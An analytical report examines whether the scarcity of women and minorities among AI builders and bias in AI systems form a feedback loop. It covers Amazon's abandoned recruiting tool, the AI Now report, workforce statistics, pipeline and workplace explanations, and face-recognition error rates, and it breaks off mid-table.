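# Does Underrepresentation Among AI Builders Reinforce Bias in AI Systems, and the Reverse?

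## What is the claimed feedback loop, and what would have to be true for it to exist?

Women and several ethnic minorities hold a small share of the jobs building artificial intelligence. In many documented cases, AI systems also work less well for these groups or portray them in stereotyped ways. Since the late 2010s, a number of scholars have argued that each problem reinforces the other, because a workforce with few people from these groups builds biased systems, which then help to keep their numbers low. This argument makes two causal claims, and each needs its own evidence.

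### Amazon's hiring tool

The usual illustration is a recruiting program that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters from interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people created 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male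 engineers' résumés. Amazon neutralised the particular terms, but nobody could guarantee that the models would not find other ways to sort men from women. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Dastin wrote that Amazon's tool learned from résumés submitted to the company. Retellings often say it learned from past hires, including *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), the report that gave the loop its best-known statement. Records of hires reflect recruiters' decisions, while records of applications also reflect people's decisions about whether to apply. Dastin does not report what the models counted as a good candidate, so it is hard to know how much each kind of decision shaped the tool.

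Dastin's account shows only part of the loop. A male-dominated industry produced male-dominated data, and a model trained on that data preferred men for technical jobs, the jobs AI builders come from. Dastin does not tie the bias to the people on the Edinburgh team or give the team's makeup. A team of women working from the same résumés might have caught the problem sooner, or might have got the same scores.

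There is also no evidence that the scores changed who got a job. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its output. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argued that software that looks for résumés like the old ones is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. That may well be true of a tool that a company keeps, but Amazon dropped this one. If anything, discovering the bias pushed the company toward diversity; one of Dastin's sources said that a new team was trying again with that as its focus.

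### The terms

Builders are the people who design, train, label data for, test and manage AI systems. The contractor who tags photographs counts, as does the research scientist. A group suffers from underrepresentation when its share among builders is lower than its share in a stated comparison population, and the choice of population can decide the answer. West and colleagues cite a figure of 18% for women among authors at leading AI conferences. Against half the world's population, that is severe underrepresentation. Against computer science majors in the United States in 2015, of whom women also made up 18%, it is none at all. (The comparison is rough, since the authors do not all come from the United States.)

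The pipeline is the path from school through further study and hiring to a job in AI. A "pipeline problem" is a shortage of candidates, as when an employer looks for women engineers and finds few among the graduates. The term doesn't cover an employer who receives plenty of good applications from women and rejects them.

Model bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or portrays social groups. Whether a system counts as biased can depend on the measure used. A face-analysis program that misclassifies darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men is biased by error rate, but might not be by another measure. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) defines bias as an inclination for or against a person or group, "especially in a way considered to be unfair". The definition used here leaves out the judgement about fairness so that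 a difference can be measured before deciding whether it is unfair.

Allocative harm occurs when a group loses jobs, loans, care or other goods because of a system's decisions. West and colleagues describe a commercial health algorithm that was far more likely to enrol white patients in extra-care programmes than black patients in comparable health. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or omits a group in its output. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* includes a current example from UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, in which language models link women with "home" and "family", and men with "business" and "career". Either kind of harm could in principle feed back into the workforce. A screening tool might reject women engineers, and a picture generator that draws every engineer as a man might discourage girls from becoming engineers.

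### One report, two claims

West, Whittaker and Crawford wrote *Discriminating Systems* for the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, after a year-long pilot study that reviewed existing literature. They begin by observing that a handful of companies and elite university laboratories develop almost all large-scale AI. In the West these places are very white, affluent and male, and they have a history of discrimination and harassment. West and colleagues argue that this history and biased AI systems harm the same people. Scholars and companies had tended to treat staff diversity and system bias as separate subjects, which they think was a mistake.

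So far the argument is about who suffers. It becomes causal when they describe the relation between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools as "a feedback loop that is shaping the AI industry and its tools". Three pages earlier, however, they call the industry's diversity and bias problems "two versions of the same problem".

In a feedback loop, the makeup of the AI workforce changes AI systems, and those systems in turn change the makeup of the workforce. But underrepresentation and biased systems could also occur together because they share a cause. Wider social inequality, for example, might keep women out of AI jobs and also fill the world's text and photographs with stereotypes that models then learn. If that were the only connection, reducing one problem would not reduce the other, and there would be no loop.

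Whether there is a loop or only a common cause matters in practice. West and colleagues hold that fixing bias in systems requires fixing workforce diversity, "and vice versa", which follows if there is a loop. If there is only a common cause, a company could hire a representative staff, keep the same data and customers, and see no change in its models. Late in their report, West and colleagues ask whether a more diverse staff would necessarily address the deeper problems that AI systems pose for communities. They conclude that the aim should not be simply to diversify a privileged class of technical workers and hope for greater equity. Those passages fit a common cause better than a loop.

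The claimed loop also blurs the difference between underrepresentation and workplace discrimination. West and colleagues write about workplaces with discriminatory practices, but such workplaces don't always have few women. A firm could employ women in proportion to their numbers and underpay all of them.

The chapter "From Workforces to AI Systems: The Discrimination Feedback Loop", whose title names only one of the two directions, is a good catalogue of biased systems. It includes search engines that returned sexualised images for "black girls", advertisements for arrest records that appeared beside racially associated names, and the health algorithm described above. But no study in the catalogue compares systems built by different teams, or even records who was on the team. When the chapter traces a bias to its origin, that origin is usually social. For example, only 7% of the images in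 Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of face photographs, show black people. West and colleagues offer a common-cause explanation, that the pictures came from the news media of the early 2000s, which mostly featured white men in positions of celebrity and power. The chapter comes closer to a builder's choice with Facebook, which offered users 58 gender options but reduced them to three in its database. Even there, West and colleagues point to the commercial value of tidy advertising categories, a motive that a more diverse team would also have had.

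The best evidence on whether AI systems affect who builds them is a study of how Facebook delivered job advertisements. Although the advertisements had the same target audience and the advertisers intended no skew, the system showed lumber jobs disproportionately to white men, supermarket cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to black users. The feedback loop needs this sort of mechanism, in which an AI system steers people towards work along stereotyped lines. However, none of these jobs involves building AI, and the study measured who saw the advertisements, not who took the jobs. In another case, Amazon reportedly tried to discredit an audit by two women of colour that had found bias in its face-analysis service. A biased product did lead to an attack on the standing of people in the field, but the attack came from the company, not from the model's outputs.

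The paper lists workplace culture, imbalances of power, harassment, exclusionary hiring, unfair pay and tokenism as causes of people leaving AI or avoiding it, but it does not list biased AI systems.

The loop may still exist, but *Discriminating Systems* was a pilot review, meant as the first stage of a longer project, and could not measure it. Anyone who cites it as having established a feedback loop is citing a hypothesis. The separation it criticized persists in software engineering research, which still does not usually discuss biased systems and team dynamics together, according to *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026). *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists "homogeneous team composition" among the warning signs of bias, based on what practitioners said. Practitioners may know things that researchers have not measured, but their opinions do not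 replace a comparison of teams.

### Crawford's essay and Gebru's chapter

Kate Crawford, one of the three authors, had raised the subject three years earlier in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford argued that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in everyday algorithms. The "white guys" are the people who set the agenda. In a passage that Boing Boing excerpted, Crawford observes that affluent white men are the loudest voices on superintelligence, perhaps because for them it is the biggest threat. Crawford attributes the failures of face recognition, however, to training data. A system that learns from photographs of mostly white people will have a harder time with everyone else. A reader can therefore accept Crawford's point about whose problems get attention without accepting the one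 about data, or the reverse.

Two years later, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini focused on the builders in *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (2018), also in the New York Times. She described wearing a white mask so that face-detection software would detect her face, and wrote that designers' priorities and prejudices, conscious or not, shape AI systems.

The fullest statement of the claim is in *Race and Gender*, a handbook chapter by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2019). It makes two separate arguments, one of which concerns hiring. Suppose a technology company is hostile to women and to black and Latino staff. It hires few of them, and those it hires struggle to win credit or promotion. The company then trains a model on its records to predict who will succeed. The model learns, accurately enough, that people from these groups tend not to succeed there, and it recommends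 other candidates. Those candidates get the jobs and do well in a workplace that suits them. Their success enters the records, which makes the data for training the next model even more lopsided. Gebru calls this a runaway feedback loop.

The other argument is that "who creates the technology determines whose values are embedded in it". Gebru's main case is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Gebru finds it difficult to imagine such a mistake if Palestinians and other Arabic speakers had dominated the field of machine translation. That may be right, but Gebru also notes that research focuses on the languages that matter to funders and to companies in Silicon Valley. A team of Arabic speakers with the same funders might therefore have worked on French instead.

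A stronger case is the audit of commercial face-analysis systems by Gebru and Buolamwini, both black women. They tested the systems by skin type and gender together, which nobody had done before, and both cite their own life experience as a reason for doing it that way. Within six months of publication, Microsoft and IBM had released new versions. The testers' identity plausibly affected what happened to the models, but this is one case without a comparison group, and the testers worked outside the companies.

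Gebru's two arguments would form a full loop between the workforce and the systems if they were connected, but the chapter does not connect them. The hiring argument does not depend on the argument about values, because it would apply in the same way if a hospital used the model to hire nurses.

### The data loop is something else

Gebru's hiring example belongs to a family of feedback loops that researchers understand much better, in which models learn from data that earlier models helped to shape. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which a biased model produces biased outcomes, those outcomes become training data, and the next model comes out more biased. In the paper's toy model, bias compounds like interest. Multiplying it by 1 each round changes nothing, but multiplying it by 1.1 raises it to about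 1.6 times its starting level after five rounds.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise definition. It diagrams automated decision-making as a chain of parts, with a feedback loop existing when the final decision becomes an input to an earlier part. The decision can change which people come up for a decision, what those people are really like, what the system can observe about them, how their cases turn out, or the data that trains the model. These five types covered every example in the 24 papers reviewed. The builders, who choose the features and set the threshold, are not part of the chain, and the diagram shows no feedback to them.

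The type of feedback loop most like the workforce loop changes who takes part. If a college admits few members of a group this year, fewer may apply next year. Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar process on an online platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group that was on average less interested in the item being recommended. Users left when the system did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk to 89 users. The simulation would look very like the claimed loop if the users were applicants to an AI laboratory, but the background of whoever wrote the software plays no part in it.

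The simulations also suggest that a feedback loop need not be "runaway", since it can amplify bias and then level off, or even reduce bias. In one simulation, the group's share settled at 8.9%. In another, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and feedback from users' real behaviour eliminated the error.

Writers often blur the two loops. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a practitioner says a fraud-detection system "creates its own feedback loop targeting the same people again", which is a data loop. Ntoutsi and colleagues, in one sentence about "pernicious feedback loops", give both developer communities and image collections as examples of underrepresentation, as if a shortage of women programmers and a shortage of photographs of women worked the same way. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) distinguishes more carefully between static bias and feedback loops.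 It uses Amazon's tool as an example of static bias from historical data, and predictive policing as an example of a feedback loop, in which patrols generate the arrest records that justify more patrols.

A thought experiment separates a data loop from a workforce loop. If a developer replaced its whole team but kept its records, a data loop would continue. If it kept the team but trained on fresh data that no earlier model had influenced, the data loop would stop, but a workforce loop would continue.

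### Two links and a rival

The workforce loop needs both of the following claims:

1. (First link) Who the builders are affects model bias. With different builders, the systems would treat or portray the group differently.
2. (Return link) Model bias affects who becomes or remains a builder. With less biased systems, more of the group would enter AI work or stay in it.

The rival explanation is that a third factor, such as wider social inequality, causes both underrepresentation and model bias, and neither affects the other.

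The first link would be doubtful if teams of different makeup, working to the same brief, kept producing equally biased models on a measure chosen in advance. One small study that found no difference would be weak evidence, because it could easily miss a real effect. A study could also miss an effect by giving every team the same finished dataset as a control, because choosing and labelling data is part of what builders do and may be where their background matters most.

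Finding that biased systems don't change the flow of people into AI work would be strong evidence against the return link. For example, employers who adopt a biased screening tool would hire the same share of women for AI jobs as similar employers who don't, and people who see stereotyped pictures of programmers would apply for those jobs and stay in them at the same rates as people who see balanced pictures. The comparison has to be with what would have happened without the biased system, because a biased tool that replaces a more biased recruiter would raise women's share of hires.

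The two links form a loop only if the bias that builders influence also influences who becomes a builder, and only if it concerns the same group in both cases. Otherwise, they are two separate effects. For example, a more diverse team might well produce a face-recognition system that makes fewer errors on dark skin, but it is much less obvious that those errors were keeping black engineers out of AI jobs.

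The common cause is the easiest of the three to overlook because it predicts the same pattern that people cite as evidence for the loop. United Nations University's *The AI gender trap* reports that women make up 30% of the AI workforce and that 44% of AI systems show gender bias, and it presents the bias as a measurable consequence of the underrepresentation. UN Women voiced a similar fear in February 2026, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026), that the gender imbalance among AI's developers is helping to build bias into the technology. The fear may be justified, but United Nations University's two figures don't establish that either causes the other, because an unequal society would produce both without a loop.

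If one problem shifted after a change that affected only the other, that would count against a pure common cause. For example, a company's staff might change sharply for reasons unrelated to its products, while its data sources and market stayed the same. If the bias of its models then shifted, social inequality alone could not explain the shift. But if firms in the same country with very different staffs kept producing similarly biased models, the common cause would seem more likely and the first link less likely. Both explanations could also be true, and the question would then be how much of the pattern each accounts for.

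## Who builds AI, and what keeps other people out?

Women took 26% of the AI jobs that American employers filled in 2025, and half of the other jobs. LinkedIn calculated these figures from its members' profiles and published them in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Other recent counts of women in AI range from 17% to about half, mostly because they use different definitions of who works in AI.

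The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, contains two of these counts. One covers LinkedIn members with AI skills or AI jobs. The other covers "authors and inventors", whom the data company Zeki identified through their papers, datasets and models. For Europe, *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) sorts professional profiles into tiers by how closely each person works with deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. WomenTech Network's compilation, *Women in AI Statistics 2026*, adds a figure for doctorates, taken from a US government survey.

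| Women's share | People counted | Place and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Data annotators | US, 2025 | Axios |
| 36.7% | People in non-technical AI jobs, or with an interest in AI | EU, 2025 | Pal and colleagues |
| 34.3% | LinkedIn members with AI skills or AI jobs | US, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 27.7% | AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 26% | New hires in AI jobs | US, 2025 | Axios |
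| 24.9% | Software and data professionals | EU, 2025 | Pal and colleagues |
| 20.9% | AI researchers and engineers | EU, 2025 | Pal and colleagues |
| 18% | New hires with the title "member of technical staff" | US, 2025 | Axios |
| 17.3% | New doctorates in AI research | US, 2024 | WomenTech Network |

AI builders do very different jobs. Axios puts median pay at $51,000 for a data annotator and $223,000 for a member of technical staff, a common title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories. Annotators' judgements go directly into a model, but annotators usually follow instructions someone else wrote. If the effect of underrepresentation on bias depends on who writes those instructions, counting annotators as builders hides much of the underrepresentation that matters.

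The "member of technical staff" figure is also the closest available substitute for a count at the leading laboratories, but it is a loose one because other companies use the title too. In 2019 West and colleagues cited figures showing that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Those figures cover only research staff at two companies, so the newer 18% doesn't show an improvement.

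A small number of organisations make most of the important systems. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable new models in 2025, of which OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42. A national average for AI workers may be a poor guide to who is on the teams behind those models. No such average is available for China, where Alibaba is based. Pal and colleagues left China out of their gender figures because few people there use the profile sites they relied on, and Zeki's data also excludes it. China produced 30 of the year's notable models, compared with 50 from the United States.

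AI now does some of the building. According to Infobae, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. This report uses "builders" to mean only people, but a new model's biases may now come partly from choices an older model made. A change of staff may therefore affect fewer of the choices that shape a model's biases than it once would have.

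### Countries, companies and race

According to Stanford HAI, women's share of AI talent among LinkedIn members in 2025 ranged from 23% in Brazil to 42% in Romania. It was 38% in Singapore, 31% in India, 30% in the United Kingdom and 25% in Germany. If a simple version of the common-cause explanation were right, and inequality in the wider society kept women out of AI, the share should be higher in more equal countries, but it was 28% in Norway and 33% in Saudi Arabia. In Zeki's count of authors and inventors, Saudi Arabia had the highest share, at 32%, and Japan the lowest, at 17.5%. Saudi women with LinkedIn profiles may be an unusually educated group, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation, but the explanation needs to define inequality more specifically than by a country's general record.

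LinkedIn also compared about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. Women held 27% of AI jobs at AI companies and 31% of those at other companies. Josie Cox explains in the newsletter The Persistent that an AI company is one where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related.

The figure for the top of these companies is 13%, but sources describe it differently. LinkedIn's own phrase, which CIO Dive quotes, is "C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies". That is a narrower group than all executives at AI companies, and it presumably excludes a finance chief with no AI background.

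LinkedIn describes a "triple penalty". After it accounted for factors such as country and type of role, women's share was about 15 percentage points lower in the C-suite than below it, 10 points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs and 5 points lower at AI companies than at other firms. *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) gives the last two gaps as percentages, which makes them sound much smaller than they are. (Taking 5% off a share of 31% leaves about 29%, while taking off 5 points leaves 26%.) "Penalty" is also a strong word for the gap that remains after adjusting a comparison of profiles, because LinkedIn's figures do not show whether firms promote unfairly, fewer women apply or many left years earlier.

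There is much less data on race. Stanford HAI compared American graduates in AI software subjects in 2024 with all graduates at the same level. Black, Hispanic, Native American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students were underrepresented at every level from associate's degrees to doctorates. Asian and multiracial students were overrepresented. White students were slightly underrepresented, except among doctorates. Two-thirds of master's graduates came from abroad, and American racial categories were not designed to describe them.

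Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people made up a smaller share of computing faculty in the United States and Canada than of American faculty in general. So did women, except Asian women. These differences matter because underrepresentation and bias can reinforce each other only if they affect the same group. A claim about "women" may be true of black women but false of Asian women, and most available counts cannot show the difference.

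### Has the share changed?

Axios concludes that the AI boom "is widening the divide". The evidence for a trend in either direction is weak.

In 2018 the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn put women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide. An apparently comparable figure for 2024 is 30.5%, but the definition seems to have changed in between. According to figures that WomenTech Network collected, women's share varied between 21% and 23% over the four years covered by the 2018 report, while a later series from the same two organisations puts it at about 26% in 2016. Within the later series the share rose to 30% by 2022, about half the increase that the headline figures imply. Stanford HAI describes the national ratios as mostly flat since 2016, and finds that Zeki's ratios have been flat in almost every country since 2010.

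The 26% of American hires in 2025 and the 34.3% of American AI talent cover different kinds of workers, so comparing them doesn't show that the share is falling. The 18% of conference authors that West and colleagues cited can't be compared directly with Zeki's figures either, because Zeki counts people who release datasets and models as well as people who write papers.

The best evidence of a decline comes from one job title, "member of technical staff". Women's share of people with that title fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026, according to WomenTech Network's summary of the LinkedIn report. But the title has become more common, so people who hold it in 2026 may do different work from those who held it in 2021.

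Pal and colleagues found that between April 2024 and September 2025, women's share of AI researchers and engineers fell from 21.4% to 19.3% in Germany and rose from 23.8% to 24.6% in France. They warn against reading the French increase as progress. France was attracting fewer AI workers from abroad, most of whom are men, so women's share could rise without any more women entering the field. They describe changes of this size as early signals.

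### How good are the numbers?

Many of the figures that appear to confirm one another come from LinkedIn. The company supplied the data for its own August report, Stanford HAI's count of AI talent, and *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (Baller and Baird, 2025), its joint paper with the World Economic Forum. West and colleagues criticised LinkedIn-based estimates in 2019.

One problem is that people report their own skills. *LinkedIn data*, a methods page at the OECD's AI observatory, explains how LinkedIn measures the spread of AI skills. LinkedIn collects the skills that members in an occupation list on their profiles and gives more weight to those distinctive of the occupation than to those that everyone lists. It then calculates what share of the top 50 are AI skills, so an occupation with five would score 10%. The method includes no check that members have the skills they list. If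 men are quicker than women to add "machine learning" after a short course, the measure will exaggerate the gender gap in AI skills.

Researchers often have to guess workers' gender. Revelio Labs, which supplied the European data, compares each person's first name with national census records and assigns whichever gender has a probability above 50%. Someone whose name belongs to women 51% of the time is therefore counted as a woman. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well for uncommon or culturally ambiguous names and cannot record anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Ambiguous names may be more of a problem in AI than in most professions because so much of its workforce has moved between countries.

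The European tiers also depend on AI, because a language model, Llama 3.1, sorted the profiles into tiers. It agreed with human classifiers on 80 of 100 test profiles. If its mistakes were unrelated to gender, they would blur the differences between tiers, and the real drop in women's share from the least to the most technical jobs would be steeper than the table shows. But if the model tended to classify women's profiles as less technical, it would create some of that drop. Pal and colleagues report the overall accuracy, but separate figures for women and men would be more useful.

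Until recently, the companies' own diversity reports gave a partial check. Google published its first in 2014 and Meta followed about a month later, according to Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. In 2025 Google, Meta and Microsoft all stopped publishing them. Meta's last report, published in 2024, covered its 2023 workforce. A spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that future disclosure depended on "the legal & policy landscape". Microsoft published its last report in October 2024 and confirmed to ESG Dive (2025) that it would not publish another in 2025. It preferred stories and videos, and its communications chief told HR Brew, in *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), that the company had "evolved beyond" a traditional report.

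The retreat went beyond the technology industry. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025) reports that the share of large American companies disclosing key diversity figures fell, with disclosure of figures for women among the sharpest declines. Disclosure of the minority share of the general workforce held steady.

The old reports covered whole companies and did not count AI builders separately, so a salesperson weighed as much as someone who trains models. Microsoft (2024) gave worldwide gender figures but racial figures mainly for the United States. Still, outsiders could use the reports to follow one employer over several years. In 2020 Google set a goal of raising the representation of underrepresented groups in its leadership by 30% within five years. It abandoned targets of this type in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that by 2024 the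 black share of leaders had risen from 2.6% to 5.1%, the Hispanic share from 3.7% to 4.3% and the share of women from 26.7% to 32.8%. In the workforce as a whole, 5.7% of staff were black and 7.5% Latino. Abrupt policy changes like Google's could serve as a natural experiment, but their effects will be hard to study if companies no longer publish these figures.

### Too few candidates?

Employers have long said that they cannot hire people who don't apply. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer, Maxine Williams, wrote that representation in technology would depend on more people gaining skills "through the public education system". For women in the United States, degree figures support this explanation. In 2023 women received 24% of bachelor's degrees in computing and related subjects, 35% of master's degrees and 27% of doctorates, according to Stanford HAI. CIO Dive reports that 91%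 of the people hired into AI jobs have at least a bachelor's degree. If employers had picked from these graduates at random, women would have made up between 24% and 35% of AI hires, and their actual share was 26%. So most of the gap between women's share of AI hires and their share of other hires existed before anyone applied for a job.

The comparison is rough, because AI employers also hire mathematicians and physicists, and many recruits graduated long ago. It also doesn't show that employers treat women fairly. If women who persist in computing are on average better qualified than the men, hiring them in proportion to their numbers would still be unfair to them. LinkedIn counted hires, which don't show how many women applied, so its data can't support Burleigh's claim that women's low share "isn't for a lack of trying".

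A shortage of candidates is a weaker explanation for the low share of women among AI executives. Cox reports that women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, compared with 13% of executive AI roles. The generation now in senior jobs had a higher share of women among its computer science graduates than the one that followed. In the United States, women received about 37% of computer science bachelor's degrees in 1984, about 28% in 2000 and 18% by 2015. A shortage of candidates may still explain part of the gap, because many AI executives have doctorates and women's share of those was lower.

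Pal and colleagues note that women's share of Europe's technology workforce has declined even though more European women have been graduating in science and technology. Some of the obstacles they mention have little to do with technology. Childcare in the Netherlands, for instance, is among the most expensive in Europe relative to women's earnings.

For race, the shortage of graduates is real, but it can't explain why companies that recruit in the same place differ. Staffing data obtained by Reveal, an investigative newsroom, show that in 2016, the year Facebook gave its explanation, 91 large technology companies in Silicon Valley, a majority, had a higher percentage of black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook. Those companies may have had a different mix of jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

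A pipeline problem also takes a long time to correct, because new graduates change a workforce only if employers hire them. Pal and colleagues, citing Stanford HAI, report that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. If the same happens in AI jobs, the current workforce will determine the field's makeup for longer.

### Interests, brilliance and belonging

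One possible reason few women study computing is that fewer women than men want to. *Men and Things, Women and People*, a 2009 meta-analysis by the psychologists Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong, combined the results of vocational interest tests taken by about half a million people. Men leaned towards working with things and women towards working with people. The difference was 0.93 standard deviations, and few sex differences in psychology are as large. With bell-shaped distributions, this would put the average man further towards "things" than about 82% of women.

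An interest test records what people prefer after years of hearing what people like them are supposed to prefer, so its results shouldn't be treated as a fixed fact about women and computers. Women's share of American computer science degrees also halved in about three decades, and their underlying interests are unlikely to have changed that much. Interests probably explain part of the gap, but the figure of 0.93 doesn't measure how large that part is.

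In their 2009 paper *Ambient Belonging*, Sapna Cheryan and colleagues tested whether surroundings can change students' interest in computer science. Students entered a computer science classroom containing either stereotypical objects, such as a Star Trek poster and video games, or neutral ones, such as a nature poster and phone books. Women were as interested in computer science as men were when the objects were neutral, but less interested when they were stereotypical. In another of the studies, a stereotypical environment put women off even when everyone in it was a woman, which suggests that the objects had an effect apart from the number of men. The experiments measured interest at the time and did not track what the students went on to study. A change of posters may have little effect on a choice that takes years.

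Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines whether success in their subject required a special aptitude that can't be taught (*Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions Across Academic Disciplines*, 2015). The more a discipline's members believed this, the fewer women had doctorates in it. The correlation was about -0.6, so the beliefs could account statistically for roughly a third of the variation between disciplines. Disciplines where the belief was stronger also had a lower share of African Americans, but not of Asian Americans. Leslie and colleagues argue that women and African Americans are stereotyped as lacking brilliance, and are therefore discouraged from entering fields that value it, or unwelcome in them.

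The study found a correlation across disciplines, which could have other explanations. In a published comment, the economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn reported that the relationship between valuing brilliance and women's share of a field disappeared when they accounted for the math test scores of people entering each field. Cimpian and Leslie disputed their analysis. A field might also come to value brilliance because men dominate it. The findings may apply to AI, which draws heavily on mathematics and computer science, but the study did not examine AI workers.

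### Unequal workplaces

The remaining explanation is what happens to people after they enter the field, which West and colleagues blame for much of the underrepresentation. In *Why Do Women Leave Science and Engineering?* (2016), the economist Jennifer Hunt used large surveys of American graduates to study who leaves. Women left engineering at a higher rate than men, and the gap was wider than in other fields. Dissatisfaction with pay and promotion explained about 60% of that extra gap, and family responsibilities were a secondary factor. Hunt found no comparable extra gap in science. Engineering was also no longer unusual once she accounted for women's higher rate of leaving male-dominated fields in general. This supports critics of unequal workplaces, but it suggests that the problem is being outnumbered by men, or something that accompanies it, more than anything specific to technology.

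The most careful test of bias in a neighbouring profession is *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, a 2023 review by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree about a question examine the evidence together and publish a joint answer. They reviewed studies from 2000 to 2020 on people in tenure-track posts, which can lead to permanent university jobs. Women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and had an advantage in hiring. The researchers found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, though the salary gap was much smaller than people often claim.

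These findings should reduce confidence that biased hiring is the main reason so few women work in academic computing. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, where no public committee decides promotions and pay is often negotiated privately. The review also covers only women who stayed long enough to compete for an academic job, so it leaves out those who left after a bad undergraduate course or a hostile doctoral laboratory. Ceci, Kahn and Williams say that wider structural factors may still hold women back in the areas where they found no bias. Because the review is about gender, it does not measure how race affects a Black man's chances of getting a grant.

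All of these causes were at work before AI systems reached most people, and together they could produce today's shares even if biased AI had no effect. For the return link to hold, biased systems, including AI recruiting tools, would have to keep out people who would otherwise have entered the field, or strengthen an older cause such as the stereotype about brilliance. Zeki's figures give a reason to doubt that this effect has been large so far. The ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors barely moved between 2010 and 2025, while AI spread from laboratories into search engines, hiring software and chatbots. A strong return link should have lowered women's share in those years, unless something else, such as the companies' recruitment drives, was raising it. The effect could also be too recent to see. A girl who was put off computing by a chatbot at fifteen, in 2023, would have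 been only seventeen in 2025, too young to appear in the figures in any case.

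## Do AI systems work worse for the groups scarce among their builders?

AI systems often work worse for groups that are scarce among their builders, but some groups that aren't scarce also get worse results. Women and black people are scarce among AI builders in the United States, and many systems make more errors on them. East Asian people are not scarce there, yet much face-recognition software has made more errors on them too. Most of the good evidence comes from face analysis, because its questions have right answers, such as whether two photographs show the same person. None of the main tests recorded who was on the teams that built the systems, so they can show that scarcity and worse treatment tend to go together, but not that one causes the other.

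### Comparing the two lists

The broadest evidence, though also the weakest, comes from a review of reported AI incidents. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, did the review by hand in 2025 and found that almost half the incidents involved diversity or inclusion. The most prominent problems were discrimination by race, gender and age.

A collection of incidents contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Race and sex discrimination have laws and campaigners, so people recognise them quickly, while software that fails people with an unusual accent may never make the news. The collections also leave out cases where a system worked, so reviewers can't use them to work out how often one fails women compared with men. Bano and Zowghi trace the harms to training data that lacked diversity and to neglect of inclusion during design, development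 and deployment. A team of any makeup can neglect inclusion, so the neglect doesn't show who was on the teams.

Some of the harmed groups don't appear in workforce counts. The usual figures for AI workers cover gender and sometimes race, but not age or body size. When Bano and Zowghi had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot generate images of the software engineers they would recommend, the images skewed towards younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned people.

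A better comparison gives many systems the same task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) did this for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Their *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people.

A face-recognition algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It makes a false positive when it matches two different people and a false negative when it fails to match two pictures of the same person. A false negative means trying again for someone unlocking a phone, while a false positive in a police search can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

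False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The table lists the false-positive results alongside Stanford HAI and LinkedIn data on American AI graduates and workers.

| Group | Among AI graduates or workers in the US | False positives, from Grother and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
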